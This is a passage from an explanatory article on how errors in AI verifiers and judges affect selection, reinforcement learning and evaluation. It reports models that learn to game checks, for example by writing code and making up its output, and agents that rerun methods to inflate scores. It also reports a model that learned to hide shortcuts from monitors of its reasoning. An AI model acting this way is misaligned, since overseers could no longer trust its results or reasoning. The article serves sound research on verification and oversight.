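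Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A large panel can also look more reliable than it is, because its average can be steady but still nearly as biased as one judge. In a calculation in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cuts random noise to 29% of a single judge's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

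Voting can even make accepted work less reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact condition. Let *t*<sub>*m*</sub> and *f*<sub>*m*</sub> be the shares of correct and wrong work that a majority of *m* votes accepts. At a given base rate, the precision of acceptance depends only on the ratio *f*<sub>*m*</sub>/*t*<sub>*m*</sub>. It is therefore lower with *m* votes than with one exactly when

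*f*<sub>*m*</sub> / *f*<sub>1</sub> > *t*<sub>*m*</sub> / *t*<sub>1</sub>,

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whatever most judges think. If 75% of judges would accept a certain wrong answer, a large panel will almost certainly accept it. In one of Iyengar's examples, 75% of judges would accept each of 60% of the wrong answers, and only 5% would accept each of the rest. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. Suppose also that every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, so voting doesn't change which of those are accepted. If 40% of all answers are correct, precision falls from 56% with a single judge to 50% with the panel.

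A panel can accept more wrong answers than a single judge and still have higher precision. If each judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a large panel accepts all the correct answers, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition on published verdicts from eight AI judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, an older model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. About 15% would have done so if the judges had erred independently at their average rate. Going from one vote to nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, had these effects:

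| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Average highest attainable precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | × 1.05 | × 1.03 | 71.8% → 71.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | 56.9% → 63.8% |

On MATH-500 the condition barely held overall, so the eight extra votes made almost no difference. On GPQA they helped considerably. Voting can therefore help the same judges on one kind of work and not on another, and a small labelled sample is enough to estimate where it will help.

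### A cheap check before an expensive one

When a reliable check is expensive, one can use a cheap check to decide which work needs it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap check that gives each piece of work a score *w* between 0 and 1, and an expensive check, such as a human expert. The paper treats the expensive check's verdict as the truth. One can accept each piece, reject it or run the expensive check on it.

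Suppose the cheap check is well calibrated, so that *w* is the probability that the work is correct. Measure all costs in units of one expensive check, and let *C*<sub>FA</sub> and *C*<sub>FR</sub> be the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection. The expected costs of the three options are then

- accept: (1 − *w*) × *C*<sub>FA</sub>
- reject: *w* × *C*<sub>FR</sub>
- run the expensive check: 1

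Choosing the cheapest option means accepting work that scores above an upper threshold, rejecting work that scores below a lower one, and sending only the rest to the expensive check. If a false acceptance costs as much as 20 expensive checks and a false rejection as much as 5, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.2.

To be useful, the cheap check has to be calibrated and also *sharp*, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If half of the work is correct, a check that gives everything a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every piece still needs the expensive check. If it instead gave half of the work a score of 0.98 and the other half 0.02, no piece would need the expensive check, and the expected cost per piece would fall from 1 to 0.25.

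The two invented checks can serve as cheap checks too, with the probability that the work is correct after each verdict as the score. At a base rate of 50% and the same costs:

| Cheap check | If it accepts | If it rejects | Expected cost per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.5% correct: run the expensive check | 5.3% correct: reject | 0.65 |
| B | 98.4% correct: accept | 28.8% correct: run the expensive check | 0.80 |

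A is useful here for its rejections and B for its acceptances. A saves more because it settles 47.5% of the work, compared with 30.5% for B.

Nobody knows in advance whether the scores are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs to keep *t* and *f* close to chosen targets. It also runs the stronger check on a small random sample of the work it would otherwise accept or reject outright. Without that sample, its false acceptances would go undetected, which is the problem of verification bias again. The guarantee covers only the average error rates, so a particular kind of mistake may still get through often.

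In one test of the algorithm, a language model solved small Sudoku puzzles by filling in one digit at a time. Running the strong check on every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer, while the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the weak check's scores were less decisive and the trade-off was worse. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks.

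The expensive check in these experiments was right by definition. An expensive check that is itself an AI model may repeat the cheap check's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap models that return only probabilities, Jev and Decider, with language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. On the errors each cheap model was most confident about, the expensive judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time for Jev and 86.5% for Decider. If the errors were independent, they would have done so about half the time.

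Sending doubtful cases to an expensive judge therefore saved money but improved accuracy only slightly. Even with the best thresholds, chosen in hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may come from the answer key, since the human raters may have followed conventions that the models weren't told about. Jev and all the language models gave lower marks than people did on most of the rating scales.

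## What does a check's error rate allow when it selects or trains?

An AI author can attempt the same task hundreds of times, so people also use checks to select one attempt, or to reward good attempts while training a model. The same *t* and *f* have different consequences for selection and training.

### Submitting an attempt that passes

Suppose an author makes *N* independent attempts at one task, runs a check on each, and submits a random one of those that pass. If none passes, it submits nothing. With *p* as the share of attempts at this task that are correct, each attempt has

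- a probability *a* = *tp* of being correct and passing
- a probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of passing at all.

The probability that all *N* attempts fail the check is (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A random passing attempt is correct with probability *a*/*s*, however many others passed. Therefore

P(correct submission) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

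As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the expression approaches *a*/*s*, the precision of acceptance. Extra attempts raise the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing attempt is correct.

For a hard task with *p* = 0.05, the two invented checks (A accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, B accepts 60% and 1%) give:

| Attempts | Correct submission, check A | Correct submission, check B |
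|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 74.6% |
| No limit | 33.3% | 75.9% |

B overtakes A at the eleventh attempt. Rejecting a correct attempt does more harm when there are few others, but with a hundred attempts there will probably be another correct one. Getting a pass does take more attempts with B, which passes one in 25 on average, compared with one in 7 for A.

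Wrong submissions also become more common with more attempts. With check A, the chance of a wrong submission rises from 9.5% with one attempt to 67% with a hundred.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the check and larger test sets as the answer key. Programs that passed the check were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its passing attempts are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. Many of the models they tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

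They also scored each correct submission as 1 point and deducted up to 8 points for a wrong one. Even with no penalty for making more attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes it was zero. A best number such as five arises because tasks differ, which the formula for a single task doesn't capture. On one task, a passing attempt is worth the same whether it comes first or fiftieth, so the best choice is either to continue until an attempt passes or not to start. Across many tasks, the easy ones tend to produce a passing attempt early, so those still without a pass after several attempts are mostly hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

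### When some tasks are much harder than others

Iyengar extended the formula to tasks of varying difficulty by applying it to each task with that task's own rates and averaging the results. This average can be far below the result of applying the formula to the average *p*. If the author gets 10% of its attempts right on half of the tasks and can't solve the other half, the average *p* is still 5%, but the limit falls from 33% to 26% with check A and from 76% to 43% with check B. On a task the author can't solve, there is still a 63% chance that at least one wrong answer in 100 attempts passes check B.

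Real tasks vary in difficulty at least this much. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model, was correct on 27% of its attempts at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at one would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

With many more attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt reached 98%, but submitting the most common answer solved only about 43%. So on more than half of the problems, the model had found a correct answer that the vote didn't select. More attempts won't fix this, because a larger vote makes the most common answer more likely to win even when it's wrong, as it does with panels of judges.

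Drawing some attempts from a second model also helps less than hoped. Combining Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B added only 1.6 percentage points, rather than the 5 expected if they failed independently, because they mostly fail on the same problems.

Iyengar's results on SWE-bench Verified include a real example of the crossover between A and B. An AI judge gave each patch a probability of being correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method estimates all these rates from a small labelled sample. It selected no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

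### Raising the threshold

If a check gives a score, the author can make more attempts and demand a higher score. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the accuracy this approaches depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom left corner, where the check accepts almost nothing. This is because *t* and *f* both shrink as the threshold rises, and the share of accepted work that is correct depends on the ratio between them. The paper also shows that submitting the highest-scoring of *N* attempts leads to the same limit, but usually takes more attempts to reach a given accuracy.

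A few attempts per task give almost no information about that corner of the ROC curve, because their results depend on the other end. Dorner and colleagues prove that if accuracy is still rising at some number of attempts, the results so far are consistent with either no further improvement or eventual perfect accuracy. This holds even if the curve has the usual shape, with a slope that never increases from left to right.

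A check's highest scores can also be reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another. Iyengar looked at Weaver, a score that combines many weaker checks. On MATH-500 problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that AI judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for using a single judge call per answer.

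### Why the sign of J matters in training

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the check gives a reward of 1 to those that pass and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by σ, their standard deviation.

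Rad and colleagues analysed what an imperfect check does to this process. Correct attempts earn an average reward of *t* and wrong ones an average of *f*. After the division, the average difference between them is (*t* − *f*)/σ, or J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, the share of correct attempts at a task then changes by

change in *p* per step = η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right is positive except possibly J. If J is above zero, *p* rises towards 1. If J is zero, *p* has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, *p* falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", because a positive J below 1 slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

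They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the start, on about 10,000 Python problems. They changed the verdicts of the tests at random to get the *t* and *f* they wanted. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps:

| J | *t* | *f* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
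| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction is as predicted in every row. The claim about the end point remains open because the runs with noisy verdicts hadn't caught up when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on whether those runs would have caught up with more training.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ, with false acceptances doing more harm than false rejections. The equation can explain this at the start of training. When few attempts are correct, a check that never accepts a wrong attempt gives nearly every attempt a reward of 0, so σ is small and *p* rises faster. J therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

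The equation assumes small steps and ignores random variation in small groups. It also applies only if the model gets some attempts right at the start, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. It leaves out the penalty that many training methods apply when a model moves away from its original behaviour. With that penalty, *p* settles below 1 at a level that depends on J, so the error rates affect the end point after all.

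Its most important assumption is that the check's mistakes are random, meaning that *f* is the same for every wrong attempt and each verdict is in effect an independent draw.

### Random mistakes

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random mistakes in verdicts affect the training of a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems from MBPP. Each time a problem came up, they reversed all the verdicts in its group of attempts with some probability. Reversing 20% of the groups (a J of 0.6) left the final score within one percentage point of training on correct verdicts, although the 95% interval includes a loss of almost three points. Reversing 30% lowered the score by about two points, and reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially.

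Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild kind of error, because it reverses that training step but keeps the contrast between the attempts. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the verdicts on individual attempts, a 10% error rate lowered performance by about two points, though they ran that version only twice.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards (J = 0.4), while Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%. In another study, training with random rewards (J = 0) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. That model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete about 55% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 4%. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but an improvement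 in this model's score is weak evidence that a check is good.

### Mistakes that repeat

A real test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. In theory, this consistency changes the end point of training. Dorner and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model and a check that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible result of training approaches what the original model would produce by resampling until the check accepts. In that limit, the share of correct answers equals the precision of acceptance, which is also the limit for selection.

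If the verdicts were random, the best result would be 100% with any check whose J is above zero, because a wrong answer would earn less reward on average than a correct one. When the verdicts are fixed, a wrong answer that passes earns as much as a correct one, so the reward does not favour the correct answer. Actual training can end up above or below this theoretical limit, since any mixture of passing answers earns full reward.

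Zhang measured the effect in a *preregistered* experiment, one whose design and criteria for judging the results were fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. The reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, in one arm and from a separate set of about 105 per problem in the other. The arms were otherwise the same, with five runs each. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 other problems, using the larger kind of test suite.

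The arm trained on the larger test sets finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Both arms improved over the original model, so the small gap doesn't come from both failing to learn.

But the leaky tests distorted the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher in the arm that used them. About 48% of the audited false acceptances had real bugs. So training kept rewarding wrong programs, but the model hardly got worse at problems it hadn't trained on.

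According to Zhang, training selected mistakes the model already made and didn't teach it new ones. Throughout training, about 15% of rewarded programs were false acceptances. On most problems where such mistakes were common, some of the untrained models' programs that passed the original tests already produced the same wrong outputs. When a correct and a wrong program in the same group both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. When every passing program in a group is wrong, training favours only wrong programs. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass.

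Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in the share of such groups either, though for one of the models the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from repeated mistakes in the check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the correct answers were known, they could start with a perfect check and add any mistake to it. With the perfect check, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

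Random mistakes by the check only delayed learning. Systematic false rejections had the same effect, even in an extreme case where the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repeated words that kept the program from detecting English.

Systematic false acceptances had lasting effects. When the check also accepted answers that were roughly right, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50, and improvement stopped. Egashira and colleagues tried checks that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under the perfect check, because the model had learned to write Python code for the sum and then make up the output.

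A high J at the start of training doesn't rule this out. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts contain the magic word and are all wrong, while 20% of its other attempts are correct. A check whose only mistake is accepting attempts with the magic word then has a *t* of 100%, an *f* of 6% and a J of 0.94, better than check A or check B. But attempts with the word always earn the reward, while the others earn it only 20% of the time, so training will favour the word, which is much easier to learn than arithmetic.

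The outcome for a given word depended mainly on how common it was before training and on whether attempts containing it were correct more or less often than average. Egashira and colleagues call a measure of the second factor the word's *conditional advantage*. Common patterns that went with wrong answers led to collapse, and common patterns that went with correct answers led to a plateau. Rare patterns that went with wrong answers faded. The initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer started with a lower *f* but did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides.

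Using the perfect check on one step in ten was enough for improvement to be delayed rather than to stop at a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on half the steps.

The result probably differs from Zhang's because of what the model could learn from a false acceptance. In Zhang's experiment, the word "python" worked on every sum, so a single habit earned the reward everywhere. A gap in the tests for one MBPP problem rewards only wrong solutions to that problem. On the problem with the most bugs of this kind, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a trick even there.

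Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that the kind of mistake determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that the error rate determines how much is lost within each kind. Wrong answer keys fall between random errors and learnable ones. A model can't exploit them in general, but they still teach it something false. In one study, the keys contained wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

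Checks that nobody has tampered with can also make learnable mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that tended to accept answers with a typical opening for a chain of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

### How far the training results reach

Zhang tested models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short programs, and the experiment could easily have missed a true gap of 0.2 to 1.5 points. A larger model might find a pattern that works across many leaky test suites, and longer tasks give it more opportunities to find one. Egashira and colleagues used one type of arithmetic problem and planted the mistakes themselves, so their experiments show that collapse is possible but not how common it is.

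The rest of the evidence has similar limits. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train one with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checks on AI agents that carry out long tasks, and no theory of learnable mistakes comparable to the one for random mistakes. The leading AI companies train larger models on such tasks, so these results are a weak basis for predicting how a leaky check would affect that training.

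### Finding where the damage will be

For selection, the useful measure is the precision of acceptance, calculated for each task where possible. For training, when the check's mistakes are random, the useful measure is the sign of J. Both describe a check's overall effect, so neither shows on which tasks the check accepts wrong work or what habits a model might pick up.

Auditing a check's mistakes before training can help identify the problems on which it will reward wrong programs, and the audit can take little work. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 attempts at each problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false acceptances among rewarded programs during training. On the 77 problems that the audit flagged as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs were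 false acceptances, compared with 2% on the other problems.

The audit predicts where training will reward wrong programs, but not necessarily where the model will get worse. On the new problems with leaky tests, the arm trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse than the other arm with the first model, but 1.4 points better with the second. The audit still makes repairs much easier to plan, because fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false acceptances, though in some cases the faulty tests are in the larger set.

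## How can strength be measured when the author adapts to the check?

An audit before training covers the mistakes the author makes at that point. A more capable author makes different mistakes, and an author that has learned to pass the check makes mostly mistakes the check misses. A measured *f* therefore describes a specific combination of check and author.

### A stronger author, the same check

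*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Gupta and Joshi cite, measured how error detection rates fall as the author gets stronger. Fifteen language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model then judged solutions by all fifteen without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would provide only 1.6 bits of evidence that a solution by the weaker author was correct, and 0.3 bits for one by the stronger author.

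Detection probably fell because stronger authors made different kinds of mistakes, not because the problems were harder. Zhou and colleagues compared the authors on problems that every author got wrong at least once, and detection rates showed no clear trend with difficulty. Weak authors often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible errors. When a strong author overlooked a case early on, it tended to reason consistently from there, so the wrong solution looked sound.

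Mistakes in the answer key could explain a little of the effect. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, about 15% of the solutions marked wrong are actually correct for an author that is right 90% of the time, compared with about 1% for an author that is right 40% of the time. A judge that accepts those correct solutions would seem to miss more errors from the stronger author. But this would only lower a detection rate from 68% to about 58%.

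A better judge didn't help much either. Filtering the strong authors' work with GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the judge raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 percentage points. All these models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

Iyengar found the same pattern in code, using the original HumanEval tests as the check and a larger test set as the answer key. *f* ranged from 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for programs by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between *f* and the author's accuracy was 0.97.

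A passing program from the stronger author can still be more likely to be correct, because less of that author's work is wrong to begin with. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs and 97% of GPT-4o's would be correct. But the tests would provide 6.1 bits of evidence for Vicuna-7B's programs and only 1.7 for GPT-4o's.

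For checks that give a score, part of the problem is using the same threshold for every author. Iyengar studied 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each author so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would produce. The stronger author's answers score higher whether they are right or wrong.

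If Check A gives a score, the bell-curve assumption holds, and a new author's answers all score half a standard deviation higher, the check's *t* rises from 95% to 98% and its *f* from 10% to 22%. The check separates correct from wrong work as well as before, and a higher threshold would restore the old rates. A test suite that only passes or fails programs has no threshold to raise, so someone has to measure it again for each new author.

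### Average and worst-case error

These values of *f* are averages over the wrong work that a particular author produces. The *worst-case f* is the chance of acceptance for the piece of wrong work most likely to be accepted. If a check always gives the same verdict on the same work and accepts even one wrong program, its worst-case *f* is 100%, because that program passes every time. A check can therefore have an average *f* of 1%, like check B, and a worst-case *f* of 100%. The HumanEval tests showed a similar gap in Kiele and colleagues' experiment, where *f* was 12% when the author couldn't see the tests and 97% when it could.

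Computer scientists study the worst case in *interactive proofs*, a theory that dates from 1985. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover may be dishonest and may have unlimited computing power. Two properties describe how good the procedure is:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with at least some stated probability.
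- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than some stated probability, whatever its strategy. This probability is the *soundness error*.

Completeness corresponds to *t*, and the soundness error is an upper limit on the worst-case *f*.

A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s limits the chance that a wrong answer passes, even if the author adapts to the check. Suppose an author claims that the product of two large matrices, *M* and *N*, is *K*. The verifier then picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *M*(*Nr*) with *Kr*, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. If *K* is wrong, *MN* − *K* has a nonzero entry. Changing the matching entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between *M*(*Nr*) and *Kr* in that row, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. A wrong *K* therefore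 passes with a probability of at most 1/2, no matter how the author chose it.

Repeating the comparison with a new random column halves the limit each time, and after 20 repetitions it is below one in a million. This works because the verifier draws each column after the author has committed to *K*. If the matrices had more than 20 columns and the author knew all 20 random columns in advance, it could construct a wrong *K* that passes every comparison, no matter how many times the verifier repeated them.

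A fixed test suite has the same weakness, since running it twenty times produces the same verdict each time. Drawing new random inputs for each run is better, but a wrong program isn't guaranteed to fail on half of all inputs, or on any particular share of them. A program that fails on one input in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

An AI judge's verdicts can vary from run to run, but that variation isn't designed to expose errors the way Freivalds's random columns are. If a wrong argument persuades the judge 95% of the time, five independent runs will all accept it 77% of the time.

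### How much selection a check can withstand

An author can also get past a check by luck. If each wrong attempt passes independently with probability *f*, it takes 1/*f* attempts on average to get one through, which is 10 for check A and 100 for check B. Picking one attempt out of *n* is log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits of selection, so getting a wrong attempt through takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) bits. That is 3.3 bits for A and 6.6 bits for B, which is also the most evidence that passing each check could provide.

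To see how selection uses up the evidence, suppose a reader sees only an attempt that passed check B. One possible author gets every attempt at the task right, and the other gets every attempt wrong:

| Attempts made | Chance of a pass if all are right | Chance of a pass if all are wrong | Evidence from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 5.9 bits |
| 10 | 99.99% | 9.6% | 3.4 bits |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.7 bits |
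| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% | 0.0 bits |

A pass after 100 attempts is almost worthless as evidence, even though the check hasn't changed. This problem differs from the limit on the accuracy of repeated sampling because the reader doesn't know how many attempts came before the pass.

Feedback weakens a check. Suppose a check asks a program seven yes-or-no questions, so that random guessing passes one time in 128. An author that learns only that it failed, and keeps guessing at random, needs 128 attempts on average. If the check reports which answers were wrong, the author can reverse them and pass on the second attempt. A bare rejection reveals about 0.01 bits of information about the correct answers, while the full report reveals seven. The attacker in Rajan's audit benefited from its earlier failures in a similar way.

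When a check gives a score, an author can submit the highest-scoring of *n* attempts. The usual measure of selection pressure is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the submitted attempts from the author's ordinary ones:

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

To derive the formula, let *u* be the share of ordinary attempts that score lower than a given attempt. If there are no ties, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for an ordinary attempt, and its density for the best of *n* attempts is *n* × *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the submitted attempts, which is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*). The average of ln *u* for the best of *n* is −1/*n*, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

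For 100 attempts the formula gives 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. This is less than log<sub>2</sub> 100 (6.6 bits) because the best of 100 attempts isn't always among the top 1% of everything the author could produce.

### A second check that the author never sees

Bits of selection measure how hard someone has optimised against a check, but not how much less reliable the check's scores have become as a result. To measure that, researchers also score the selected work with a second, more trusted check that was not used in the selection. The difference between the two scores shows how far the first check has been over-optimised.

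Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this for reward models that predict how much people will like an answer. Because asking people at every stage would have been expensive, they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on data labelled by the gold model. They then selected or trained language models to score well with a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

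As the pressure increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score continued to improve. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the change in the gold score followed these curves:

- *d* × (α − β*d*) for the best of *n* attempts
- *d* × (α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks when *d* is α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

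Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance from the original model. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't measurably improve the gold score attainable at a given distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the trusted check, found that the second curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. In its experiments, correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't prevent over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the turning point must also depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the proxy. A limit on divergence that is safe for one reward model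 may therefore be too loose for another trained on fewer comparisons.

These results are all relative to the trusted check. The gold model is only a model of human preferences, so people might like the answers less even as the gold score rises.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used held-out checks on research done by AI agents. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They saw the scores but not the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

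For all ten kinds of behaviour, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. One trick is less likely to satisfy several benchmarks, especially because the agents' overall score was a geometric mean, which was zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

Improvement on a hidden benchmark is better evidence that the behaviour itself has changed when the benchmark differs more from the visible ones. The hidden benchmark for power seeking was an unseen set of games from one of the visible benchmarks. The one for prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes, was a new setting in which the model uses tools, so improvement on it is stronger evidence.

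A hidden benchmark also loses some of its value with use. Chen and colleagues used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further, and choosing one of eight finalists, for example, would add up to three bits of selection. They therefore used Petri for the final test and selected nothing based on its results. Petri is an automated audit in which an AI model invents scenarios and tries to elicit the bad behaviour in conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every kind of behaviour and length of conversation.

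In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model's score in the Petri audit reached 65%. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the agent in this experiment was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% is less trustworthy than a Petri result from the main experiment.

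The visible scores also make the winners look better than they are, Chen and colleagues note, because each winner had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score would be about 8 points too high. Some agents exploited this by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. These reruns made up 26 of the 39 methods that a monitor and a second review classed as cheating.

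The experiment also shows that a quality can decline undetected when a check measures it only roughly. To pass, a method had to avoid a clear loss on three tests of general ability. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these losses was large enough to fail the test, which could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for losses in all ten cases, though some cases are not fully independent because they share a model and therefore a baseline measurement.

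### When fewer detections mean less visibility

A check stays trustworthy only as long as the model isn't trained against it. Many AI companies read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, because it often shows that the model is about to take a shortcut, such as getting a program past its tests without solving the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

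Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

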